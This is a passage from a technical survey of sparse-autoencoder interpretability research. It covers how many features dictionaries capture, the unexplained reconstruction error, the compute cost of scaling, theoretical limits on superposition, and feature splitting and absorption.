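The threshold is about one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and about one per 12 million for the largest. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The transition around the threshold is gradual, so some concepts below it have latents and some above it do not.

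The team suggested Zipf's law as a possible reason. In many collections, an item's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the millionth most common concept is about ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If a dictionary learns concepts roughly in order of frequency, it needs about ten times as many latents to reach concepts that are ten times rarer.

Suppose a concept, such as a village that few people write about, appears once in a billion tokens. Then $f = 10^{-9}$ and $N \approx 10^9$, so the dictionary needs about a billion live latents, over 80 times as many as Sonnet's largest dictionary has. If 65 per cent of the latents died, as they did in Sonnet's dictionary, it would need almost 3 billion in total. If only 7 per cent died, as in OpenAI's, it would need 1.08 billion.

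The usual test for dead latents would also fail. A latent that is active on one token in a billion has about a 1 per cent chance of being active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the test would classify nearly all such latents as dead, even if they worked perfectly. Researchers would need samples of several billion tokens to tell a dead latent from a rare one.

The evidence for the rule comes from only one layer of one model, and only from concepts with single-word names. The team measured a concept's frequency by searching for its name, which also counts the verb "lead" as the metal. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so the experiment cannot show whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' text or in Sonnet's. Properties without names, such as a step in a calculation, may not follow the rule.

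A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If a borough has no latent, the dictionary may be too small to separate a feature that Sonnet has, or Sonnet itself may represent the borough as a combination of more general features, in which case nothing is missing. The coverage test does not distinguish between these possibilities.

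### The unexplained remainder

Researchers can also measure what a dictionary misses without naming any concepts, by studying the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat{h}$, which some call dark matter. For the Sonnet dictionaries, this error accounts for up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations.

If the remainder consisted only of rare features, larger dictionaries should eventually remove it. Measurements on two models suggest that they won't. For layer 20 of the open model Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, the unexplained share of the variance in a dictionary of $n$ latents follows

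$$U(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for GPT-4 that also includes the number of active latents. With 60 active latents, it becomes approximately

$$U(n) = 0.189 + 1.76\,n^{-0.189}$$

The first term in each formula is a floor that no increase in $n$ removes. The formulas give these unexplained shares:

| Latents | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 22% | 32% |
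| 16.8 million | 20% | 26% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 22% |
| No limit | 19% | 19% |

Nobody has trained a dictionary with a billion latents, so the lower rows are extrapolations. The two floors may agree closely by coincidence, since the models and layers differ. GPT-4's floor also falls if more latents are allowed to be active at once. Still, both formulas imply that a dictionary with a billion latents would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

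Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the remainder may be unstructured. They trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors and found that the error hardly fell as the dictionary grew, with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. In a real model, an unstructured component would look like a fixed minimum error at the dictionary sizes researchers can test.

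Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the remainder itself. They asked how well a linear function of the activation vector could predict the error:

$$e \approx Bh + b$$

If a dictionary left out one direction, the error would be the part of $h$ along that direction, and a linear function could predict it perfectly. A good prediction therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing whole directions or groups of directions. The team fitted $B$ and $b$ on 150,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on another 97,000.

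The linear function explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and explained less for larger dictionaries. But the part of the error it could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, if the number of active latents stayed the same. Engels and colleagues infer that the features a larger dictionary would find are in the predictable part, and that the other part has a different cause.

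They checked this by training new autoencoders on each part. These left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained in the unpredictable part and 54 per cent in the predictable part. The difference is in the expected direction but small. The latents from the unpredictable part were also harder to interpret.

When the team put reconstructions into the model, each part of the error, including the unpredictable part, raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. A slower method of choosing the latent values for each vector reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. Using the output of dictionaries from earlier parts of the model reduced the unpredictable part more.

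The size of the error was even easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of $h$ explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length. More latents improve the reconstruction, but large dictionaries still made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

Shi and colleagues warn against reading the predictable part as a list of missing features, because a linear function can predict error that has no interpretable meaning. The scores are also averages over the vector's entries, which differ from the share of the total error. A feature that follows a curve can take many latents to approximate, so some of the remainder may come from a mismatch between the method and the model's representation.

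The size of the remainder also depends on whether researchers measure its influence or its variance. For the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, Shi and colleagues report that 39 per cent of the influence along paths from the input to the output passed through error nodes with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 63 per cent with ordinary transcoders of the same total size. Part of the difference arises because cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths, which are less likely to include an error node.

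A small share of the variance can have a large effect on a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for the activation directions that most affect the probability of particular words. For the concepts tested, the best 16 directions typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a concept's vector. Swapping this component for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest of the vector was swapped instead. The experiment used proprietary models and has no known replication, but it shows why a dictionary that explains 80 per cent of the variance may not account for 80 per cent of what the model does.

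*Gemma Scope 2* still lists measuring how much autoencoders miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem.

### The cost of a billion latents

Even if a billion latents would not explain everything, they might capture many more rare concepts. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of the concepts in a leading model may take "billions or trillions of features". The cost of one billion is possible to estimate roughly from published figures, under these assumptions:

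- The model has GPT-3's dimensions, with 96 layers and a residual stream of 12,288 entries.
- All billion latents stay alive.
- For each token, the encoder computes a weighted sum for every latent. Software skips the inactive latents in all other steps.
- The training data grows from the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used for 16.8 million latents.

A dictionary of a billion latents needs one multiplication and one addition for every entry and every latent, or $2 \times 12{,}288 \times 10^9 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations per token. It is about 60 times the size of OpenAI's dictionary, so it needs 2.4 trillion tokens if the data has to grow in proportion.

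Templeton and colleagues give a reason to expect proportional growth. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, finding features that are 60 times rarer takes 60 times as much text. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear about 2,400 times in 2.4 trillion tokens, roughly as many times as a concept at the threshold frequency for OpenAI's dictionary appeared in the dictionary's training data.

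But Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needed before it stopped improving grew more slowly, as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Sixty times as many latents would then need only about 14 times as much data, or 0.57 trillion tokens. They note that this trend must eventually fail, because each latent would get less and less training signal. The two assumptions give a reasonable range:

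| | 0.57 trillion tokens | 2.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for one layer | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Operations for all 96 layers | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{27}$ |
| All layers, relative to training GPT-3 | 4,300 times | 18,000 times |
| All layers, relative to a run of $10^{26}$ operations | 13 times | 57 times |

The GPT-3 comparison assumes 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and six operations per parameter per token, or $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations in total. The last row uses a much larger training run, because GPT-3 is small by current standards. Running the language model to collect the activations adds only about 1.4 per cent to the compute for one layer. If the software did not skip inactive latents, the dictionary would need about six times as much compute.

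A dictionary for one layer would therefore take 45 to 190 times as much compute as training GPT-3, but only 14 to 59 per cent as much as training a model with $10^{26}$ operations. The larger model would probably have a wider residual stream and more rare features than GPT-3, and both would increase the compute needed for its dictionary.

Memory is another obstacle. The encoder and decoder together would have about 25 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, these would take up 49 terabytes, which would fill more than 600 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training would need additional memory.

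Templeton and colleagues judged in 2024 that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They expected that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model itself, and called this untenable. The estimate for all layers supports their judgement, and it would rise steeply with more latents, because a larger dictionary needs more operations per token and more tokens. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of latents, a trillion latents would take a million times as much computation as a billion and need 2,400 trillion tokens of text.

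Shi and colleagues report that the first Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 dictionaries, used over 20 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3. More efficient methods could change the estimate. Templeton and colleagues suggested splitting a dictionary into parts so that each token uses only some of them, which would avoid computing a billion weighted sums for every token. They also hoped to learn rare features from less data. A single dictionary for several layers might avoid some repetition between layers, although McDougall and colleagues found that multi-layer dictionaries took much more computation to train than single-layer ones.

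### Estimating the unseen from the seen

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Two dictionaries trained separately on the same layer are a little like two catches, so the same calculation might seem to give the number of features. No one appears to have published an attempt, and the calculations below use invented numbers for illustration.

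Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the sizes of the two catches and $m$ the number of animals in both. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of it should match the marked share of the whole population, so $m/n_2 \approx n_1/N$. This gives the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two dictionaries each have 10,000 live latents, and 4,000 of them match. The formula gives $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 / 4{,}000 = 25{,}000$ features.

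The formula assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch, but the frequency rule shows that some features are harder to find than others. Both dictionaries will tend to find the common features and miss the rare ones. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the 3,200 known features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. If two dictionaries recovered the same 256 features, the formula would give a total of 256, less than a twelfth of the true number, and the perfect overlap would make that estimate look especially reliable.

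Latents that match no feature cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose a model has 10,000 features and both dictionaries find all of them, but each also has 5,000 latents that reflect chance events in training. Each dictionary then has 15,000 latents, 10,000 of which match latents in the other, and the formula gives 22,500 features. Real dictionaries probably have both problems, so the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate.

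Researchers would also have to decide which latents match. Two latents for San Francisco might have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Latents can also split, which fish do not, so one latent for the city might correspond to eleven in a larger dictionary. In the first example, a stricter rule that reduced the matches from 4,000 to 2,000 would double the estimate to 50,000.

Other methods use the number of times each species appears in a single sample. In the 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. If $\Phi_i$ is the number of species caught $i$ times, the Good–Toulmin formula predicts how many new species would appear in $t$ times as much additional trapping:

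$$U(t) = t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \cdots$$

For another two years, $t = 1$, and the sum $118 - 74 + 44 - \cdots$ gives 75 new species. Beyond $t = 1$, the powers of $t$ grow quickly and the formula can become useless. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, developed versions that work for larger $t$, up to a multiple of the logarithm of the sample size, and proved that no method can do fundamentally better for every possible population. The natural logarithm of 40 billion is about 24, so even a sample of that size supports only limited extrapolation.

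Estimating the total number of species is even harder, because any number of extremely rare ones could remain unseen. Orlitsky and colleagues note that methods for estimating this total assume a known minimum frequency for every species. Researchers have no such minimum for the features of a language model.

A butterfly belongs to one species, but a token can activate hundreds of latents. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, treat observations that can show several features at once. If $K_1$ features appear exactly once in $n$ observations, the expected number of new features in the next observation is about

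$$\hat{M} = \frac{K_1}{n}$$

For example, if 50,000 latents are active exactly once in 10 million tokens, the next token should activate about 0.005 latents that have not been active before, or one every 200 tokens. Ayed and colleagues assume that observations are independent and that features appear independently of one another, but neither is true of text. A passage about Dallas will probably mention Texas, and a rare name that appears once is likely to appear again a few sentences later.

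A more basic problem is that the sample contains only latents, so researchers will never see a feature that has no latent in the dictionary, however much text they run through it. For Sonnet's largest dictionary, the method could at best estimate how many of the 34 million latents have yet to be active. Researchers can already find that number by subtracting the latents that have been active from the total.

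## How many features could a model hold in principle?

Mathematical limits on a network's capacity don't depend on any dictionary, so they might show the maximum number of features a model could have. That number depends on what "capacity" means, and Shi and colleagues list seven meanings that give vastly different answers. A few thousand dimensions can hold an astronomical number of nearly perpendicular directions, but reading features back gets harder as more of them are active at once. The number of features a network can compute grows only about as fast as its number of parameters.

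### How many directions fit

Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions and $n$ features, each with a direction of length one. If $n$ is larger than $m$, the Welch bound, from 1974, gives the smallest value that the largest overlap can have:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\phi_i^{\top}\phi_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

The bound follows from the $n \times n$ matrix of all the overlaps. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero because the directions lie in $m$ dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at $n^2/m$, when $m$ eigenvalues all equal $n/m$. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ other entries gives the expression under the root. This is the smallest possible average squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average, so the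 largest overlap is at least the root.

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is about 0.016. It is about the same for a billion, because it never rises above $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 1/64 here. The bound therefore doesn't show how many directions can fit.

Random directions give a better idea of how many fit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses directions whose entries are $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random. The chance that two of them overlap by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so a set of $n$ directions with every overlap below $\mu$ must exist if

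$$n < e^{m\mu^2/4}$$

With overlaps of up to 0.1, this formula guarantees room for the following numbers of directions:

| Dimensions | Directions |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 28,000 |
| 8,192 | 780 million |
| 12,288 (the width of GPT-3) | 22 trillion |

Every 4,096 extra dimensions multiply the number of directions by 28,000. The tolerance for overlap matters just as much. With overlaps of up to 0.2, 4,096 dimensions alone have room for about $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions. The general result behind this growth is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), under which any $N$ points fit into a number of dimensions proportional to $\log N$ with the distances between them almost unchanged.

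The amount of information the vector can hold isn't a practical limit either. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits.

### Reading back many active features

Small overlaps between pairs do not guarantee that a layer can use the features, because interference adds up. If $k$ features are active with values between −1 and 1, and every overlap is below $\mu$, the total interference on any one feature is below $k\mu$. Keeping it below $\varepsilon$ for every possible combination of active features therefore takes overlaps of at most $\varepsilon/k$. Putting this into the formula for random directions gives a sufficient width:

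$$m = \frac{4k^2 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The required width still grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but with the square of the number that are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that no linear readout can do much better, even one whose readout directions differ from the feature directions. The width must be at least of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$. If the layer is narrower, some feature has $2k$ others that each interfere with it by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of these shift the reading in the same direction, and when they are active together the error exceeds $\varepsilon$.

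Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not help, because neither can correct the order of two inputs that the weighted sum has ranked wrongly. The ReLU helped in the earlier example with two features in one dimension, but only on average, and the guarantee here has to cover every combination.

A different kind of decoder needs far less width. A linear readout measures each feature separately, so it can't take into account that another feature already explains the vector. Suppose a plane contains three feature directions, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, and only $c$ is active, with value 1. Multiplying the vector by each direction gives 0.6 for $a$, 0.8 for $b$ and 1 for $c$, so two absent features appear to be present. A sparse-optimisation decoder looks for the values with the smallest total size that add up to the whole vector:

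$$\min_f \sum_i |f_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i\,\phi_i = h$$

The decoder could explain the vector as 0.6 of $a$ plus 0.8 of $b$, for a total of 1.4, or as $c$ alone, with a total of 1. It picks $c$, which is correct. Results from compressed sensing show that, with suitable directions, this decoder recovers every combination of $k$ features from a width on the order of $k \log(n/k)$.

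The quadratic cost of a linear readout also comes from insisting on every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, analysed a linear readout that only has to work with high probability on a given set of active features. When directions are random, about half of the overlaps are positive and half negative, so most of the interference cancels. Its typical size is $\sqrt{k/m}$, whereas $k$ overlaps of typical size with the same sign would add up to $k/\sqrt{m}$. For a failure probability of at most $\delta$ and no other noise, a sufficient width is

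$$m = \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

The table compares the three guarantees for a million features, with an allowed error of one half and a failure probability of 1 per cent. The constant $C$ depends on the directions.

| Decoder and guarantee | 10 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, every combination | 22,000 dimensions | 2.2 million |
| Linear, a given combination with high probability | 1,500 | 15,000 |
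| Sparse optimisation, every combination | $115\,C$ | $920\,C$ |

For 100 active features, the strictest linear guarantee requires more dimensions than there are features, so giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer. The matching lower bound doesn't establish how many dimensions are necessary in that case, because with a million features and an error of one half, its proof covers at most 36 active features. Dictionaries for language models often have more than 100 active latents per token.

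The high-probability result is probably the more useful guide to a language model. With 100 active features out of a million, all with value 1, the typical interference in 4,096 dimensions is 0.16, and about 700 absent features would have readings above one half. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the expected number is about 0.015, so a simple threshold would nearly always find the right features. These figures assume random directions and unrelated features. In real models, features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. Vompa points out that this similarity helps with familiar combinations but makes an unusual one, such as "Christmas in July", harder to read.

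Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the residual stream, so a single layer can access features only linearly. Several layers could carry out something like sparse optimisation step by step, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such algorithms. A standard sparse autoencoder has only one encoding step. A model could therefore pack some features too densely for these autoencoders to find, although nobody has shown that language models do.

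### Computing new features

A model also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. To answer "Austin", Haiku has to combine Texas with "say a capital". The simplest version of this is an AND of two features that are either 0 or 1, which a single neuron can compute:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The AND of two inputs is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per AND, a layer could compute only as many new features as it has neurons.

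Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a network can compute different ANDs with the same neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so that it is active when at least two of its inputs are. To read off "Texas AND capital", they average the activations of all the neurons connected to both "Texas" and "capital". If both inputs are active, all of these neurons respond. If the active inputs are "Texas" and "dog", only the few neurons also connected to "dog" respond, so the average stays near zero.

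In this way a layer can compute the AND of every pair of inputs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But the power in the proof is eight, and Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs this factor alone is about 25 billion. A million inputs have 500 billion pairs, so using a separate neuron for each pair would take only 20 times as many neurons. The result shows that pairs can share neurons in principle, but it gives no useful estimate for a real layer.

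Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit by counting. They consider a network architecture that can compute any ordered list of $n$ ANDs, depending on how someone sets its parameters. The same $n$ ANDs have $n!$ possible orders, and each order needs its own setting. With $B$ bits of parameters there are only $2^B$ settings, so

$$B \ge \log_2(n!) \approx n\log_2 n - 1.44\,n$$

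Three ANDs have six possible orders and need at least three bits. A million ANDs need about 18.5 million bits. The argument also works, with a smaller constant, if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed share, below half, of a suitable set of test inputs. The proof then uses only orders that differ on so many inputs that the errors can't make one order look like another.

If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, computing $n$ features takes on the order of $n \log n$ parameters. A layer with $m$ neurons that reads from $m$ others has about $m^2$ parameters, so a network with a fixed number of such layers can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features. This was the first proof that the number of features must grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of neurons.

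For a model with a trillion parameters and one bit per parameter, the equation $n\log_2 n - 1.44\,n = 10^{12}$ gives about 30 billion features. With 16 bits per parameter, the answer is about 430 billion. If we ignore constants, the ceiling is in the tens of billions.

This ceiling applies to an architecture that can compute every list of a certain kind. A trained model computes only one list, so the ceiling does not estimate how many features it has. A regular list can have a very short description. For example, "all pairs of these million inputs" specifies 500 billion ANDs, which is why Hänni and colleagues' construction does not contradict the ceiling. A trained model could exceed the ceiling if its list of features were similarly regular.

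The ceiling also depends on whether the order of the outputs matters. If only the set of ANDs matters and the network may make some errors, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits grows in proportion to $n$. The ceiling for a trillion parameters would then be closer to a trillion features. A real model could also hold far fewer features than either figure, because training need not use every parameter to compute a separate feature.

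Adler and Shavit suggest one way to extend the argument to language models. Suppose someone trained the same architecture on many shuffled versions of a text with $r$ words. If every sufficiently different order produced a clearly different model, the parameters would need at least on the order of $r\log r$ bits. Adler and Shavit didn't try to prove that the models would differ.

### How close a network can get to the ceiling

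Adler and Shavit also designed a network that nearly reaches their limit. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both inputs there. With a bias of −1, the whole channel is active only if both inputs are. Channels overlap, which creates noise, so the next step averages over each channel and applies a threshold to remove it. Inputs that appear in many ANDs would cause too much interference, so the design handles them separately. The network needs about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ neurons, while the lower limit is about $\sqrt{n\log n}$. For a billion ANDs, the first number is about five times the second, ignoring constant factors.

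The basic design allows only two inputs to be active at a time. Allowing $k$ active inputs multiplies the number of neurons needed by about $k\,2^k$ times a logarithmic factor. Leaving out the logarithm, that is more than 10,000 for ten active inputs and about $10^{32}$ for a hundred, which makes the design impractical. Nobody seems to have shown that a network can get near the ceiling with as many active features as language models appear to have.

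In networks with many layers, small errors can also grow from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues put an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs. They sketch a proof that a network of width $m$ can imitate a logical circuit of width about $m^{1.5}$. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 260,000 features per layer, compared with 1.4 million from $m^2/\log_2 m$. Both figures ignore constant factors, and the first also ignores logarithmic factors.

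More recently, *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculated some of the constants for the number of dimensions a vector needs so that separate threshold units can compute every pairwise AND from it. The calculation assumes random directions and random combinations of $k$ active features out of $n$. If $k$ is small enough, the vector needs between $2k\ln n$ and $16k\ln n$ dimensions. It needs the most when the expected number of errors must approach zero and each unit's threshold is the midpoint between its target inputs. It needs fewer if only the chance of any error must approach zero, because a rare bad input can produce many errors at once, which raises the expected number of errors more than the chance of an error. Tuning the threshold further lowers the number of dimensions needed.

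These choices matter much less at realistic sizes. For a million features with 100 active, Li and colleagues' fuller formulas give between about 21,000 and 29,000 dimensions. These results limit the width of the stored vector, not the number of units that read it. They don't conflict with the parameter limit, because each AND has its own unit with its own parameters.

### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments on this problem. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. This network had a lower error than one that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that its neurons were jointly computing more than 50 features. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the experiment's design had added a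 mixture of the other features to each target. Without this mixture, the network lost its advantage.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixture and changed how training measured errors. With squared error, the network's 50 neurons computed 50 of the 100 features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network approximated all 100. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

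Networks can also learn the method that Adler and Shavit designed. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found overlapping output channels in small networks trained on pairwise ANDs. They suggest that training often produces overlapping channels because channels can be arranged in many more ways when they overlap than when they are separate.

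Researchers can compare the overlaps in a language model's dictionary with the theoretical minimum. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) does this for 40 released matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. It divides each matrix's average squared interference under the best linear readout by the Welch minimum. Random directions scored almost exactly 1, so a score near 1 does not show that training has found an efficient arrangement. The released matrices scored between 1.006 and 1.20, so they all had more interference relative to the minimum than random directions did.

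The way the autoencoder is trained does not seem to be the main cause of the excess, because autoencoders trained in the same way on a model with random weights scored only 1.004 to 1.007. The excess therefore probably reflects what the model has learned. Related features may lie close together because that is useful to the model, even if it wastes space. The excess is small on average, at up to 20 per cent, but it is uneven. In every released matrix, the guarantee that a linear readout can recover every feature failed with between 4 and 40 fewer features active than in a random matrix of the same shape.

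*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much of its capacity a trained layer uses. It takes each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder and calculates an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four equally active latents count as four features. If one has 97 per cent of the activity and the other three have 1 per cent each, the four count as about 1.2. This count measures how a layer divides its activity, but it is a poor guide to the number of distinct features because rare ones hardly affect it. The count also depends on the autoencoder having found the right latents.

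Even a perfect readout could overcount features, because untrained networks also have linearly readable properties. Hänni and colleagues proved that the AND of every pair of inputs can be read linearly from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A count of everything readable in a trained model would include many such by-products alongside the features that affect its output.

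## Is there one correct list of features?

If untrained networks also have linearly readable properties, a count of features needs a rule for what belongs on the list. Most work with sparse autoencoders assumes that the model itself has a definite set of features, which a good enough tool would find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete and atomic. An atomic feature does not break down into smaller ones. There is now good evidence that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set, but this does not settle whether a model has one.

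### The strong feature hypothesis

The argument for a definite list has four premises:

1. The model represents everything it works with as directions in its activations.
2. Each direction stands for one indivisible feature.
3. Each feature has a single meaning, which a person can state without knowing the rest of the model.
4. A large enough dictionary contains all of these directions.

If all four are true, a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the model. Critics call this combination the strong feature hypothesis. Few researchers may hold it in full, but any plan to prove a model safe by listing and checking all its features depends on something close to it.

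Experiments support the weaker claim that many features are directions. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent is evidence about that one feature, and even thousands of similar successes would not show that the model stores everything this way. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the first move led to better positions, but no variable in the program contains that reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit, because a system can act on it without a separate item that represents it. Some of a language model's knowledge could be tacit too, so a missing latent doesn't always mean that the dictionary is too small.

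The premise about meaning is also doubtful. Many computer programs have a loop counter, which records how many times a step has run. The counter has a clear role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A language model may have similar variables. These would be real features, but someone who read the passages that activate them might never work out what they do.

### Latents that split

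"Dog" could be a single concept or a combination of many breeds, and dictionaries of different sizes divide concepts differently. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, for example, had between one and eleven latents for San Francisco. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

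A split can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case L and another for those that start with a capital L. Both latents are easy to recognise, and it could be useful to have either separate latents for the two cases or a single latent for both.

But splitting can also occur when a feature has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two latents. Makelov and colleagues also found a property in GPT-2 small that had only two possible values but was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme.

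The sparsity penalty can also favour latents that combine features. Suppose a model represents an object's colour and shape separately, with three possible values for each. A dictionary of six latents, one for each value, can describe every object with two active at a time, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, the latent values for a blue square add up to 2 with separate latents and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with the combined one. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the nine combinations, even though the model has six features.

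### Absorption and hedging

Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one's job, is more troublesome than a harmless split. Chanin and colleagues show how it arises with a general feature that is active on 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one that is active on 5 per cent, always together with the general one. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word that starts with S. If the two features have perpendicular directions and each has value 1 when active, there are two ways to reconstruct them perfectly:

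| Active features | Share of inputs | Latent values without absorption | Latent values with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| General only | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

With absorption, the second latent's direction is halfway between the two features, so that latent can represent both by itself. The latent values add up to $0.20 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$ on average without absorption, and to $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41 \approx 0.27$ with it. The penalty therefore favours the dictionary with the misleading general latent. The team's autoencoder learned the absorbed version when trained on data of this kind, but recovered all the features when they were independent. Absorption does not depend on superposition, since the feature directions here do not overlap.

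The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", and a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, which compensated for the lower similarity. Switching off the "short" latent sharply lowered the model's score for the correct first letter. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

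The team found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries it tested. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35 per cent, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. The tests cover only first letters and use thresholds the researchers set by hand, so the rates may not apply to other features.

Dictionaries that are too narrow have a different problem, called hedging. An autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together. Changing the number of active latents does not solve this, because having too few also encourages the autoencoder to mix correlated features, and having too many allows other kinds of mixing.

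A merged latent is sometimes correct. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the model itself merged correlated features when it had too few dimensions to represent them separately, so a dictionary with one latent for the pair would describe that model accurately. Researchers need evidence from the model to tell whether the model or the dictionary merged the features.

### Taking dictionaries apart

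Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete by moving latents between them, a method they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Then they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A latent that lowered the error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it mostly duplicated something already there.

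Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43 per cent) had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. One of these was a latent for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, as one would expect. But some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

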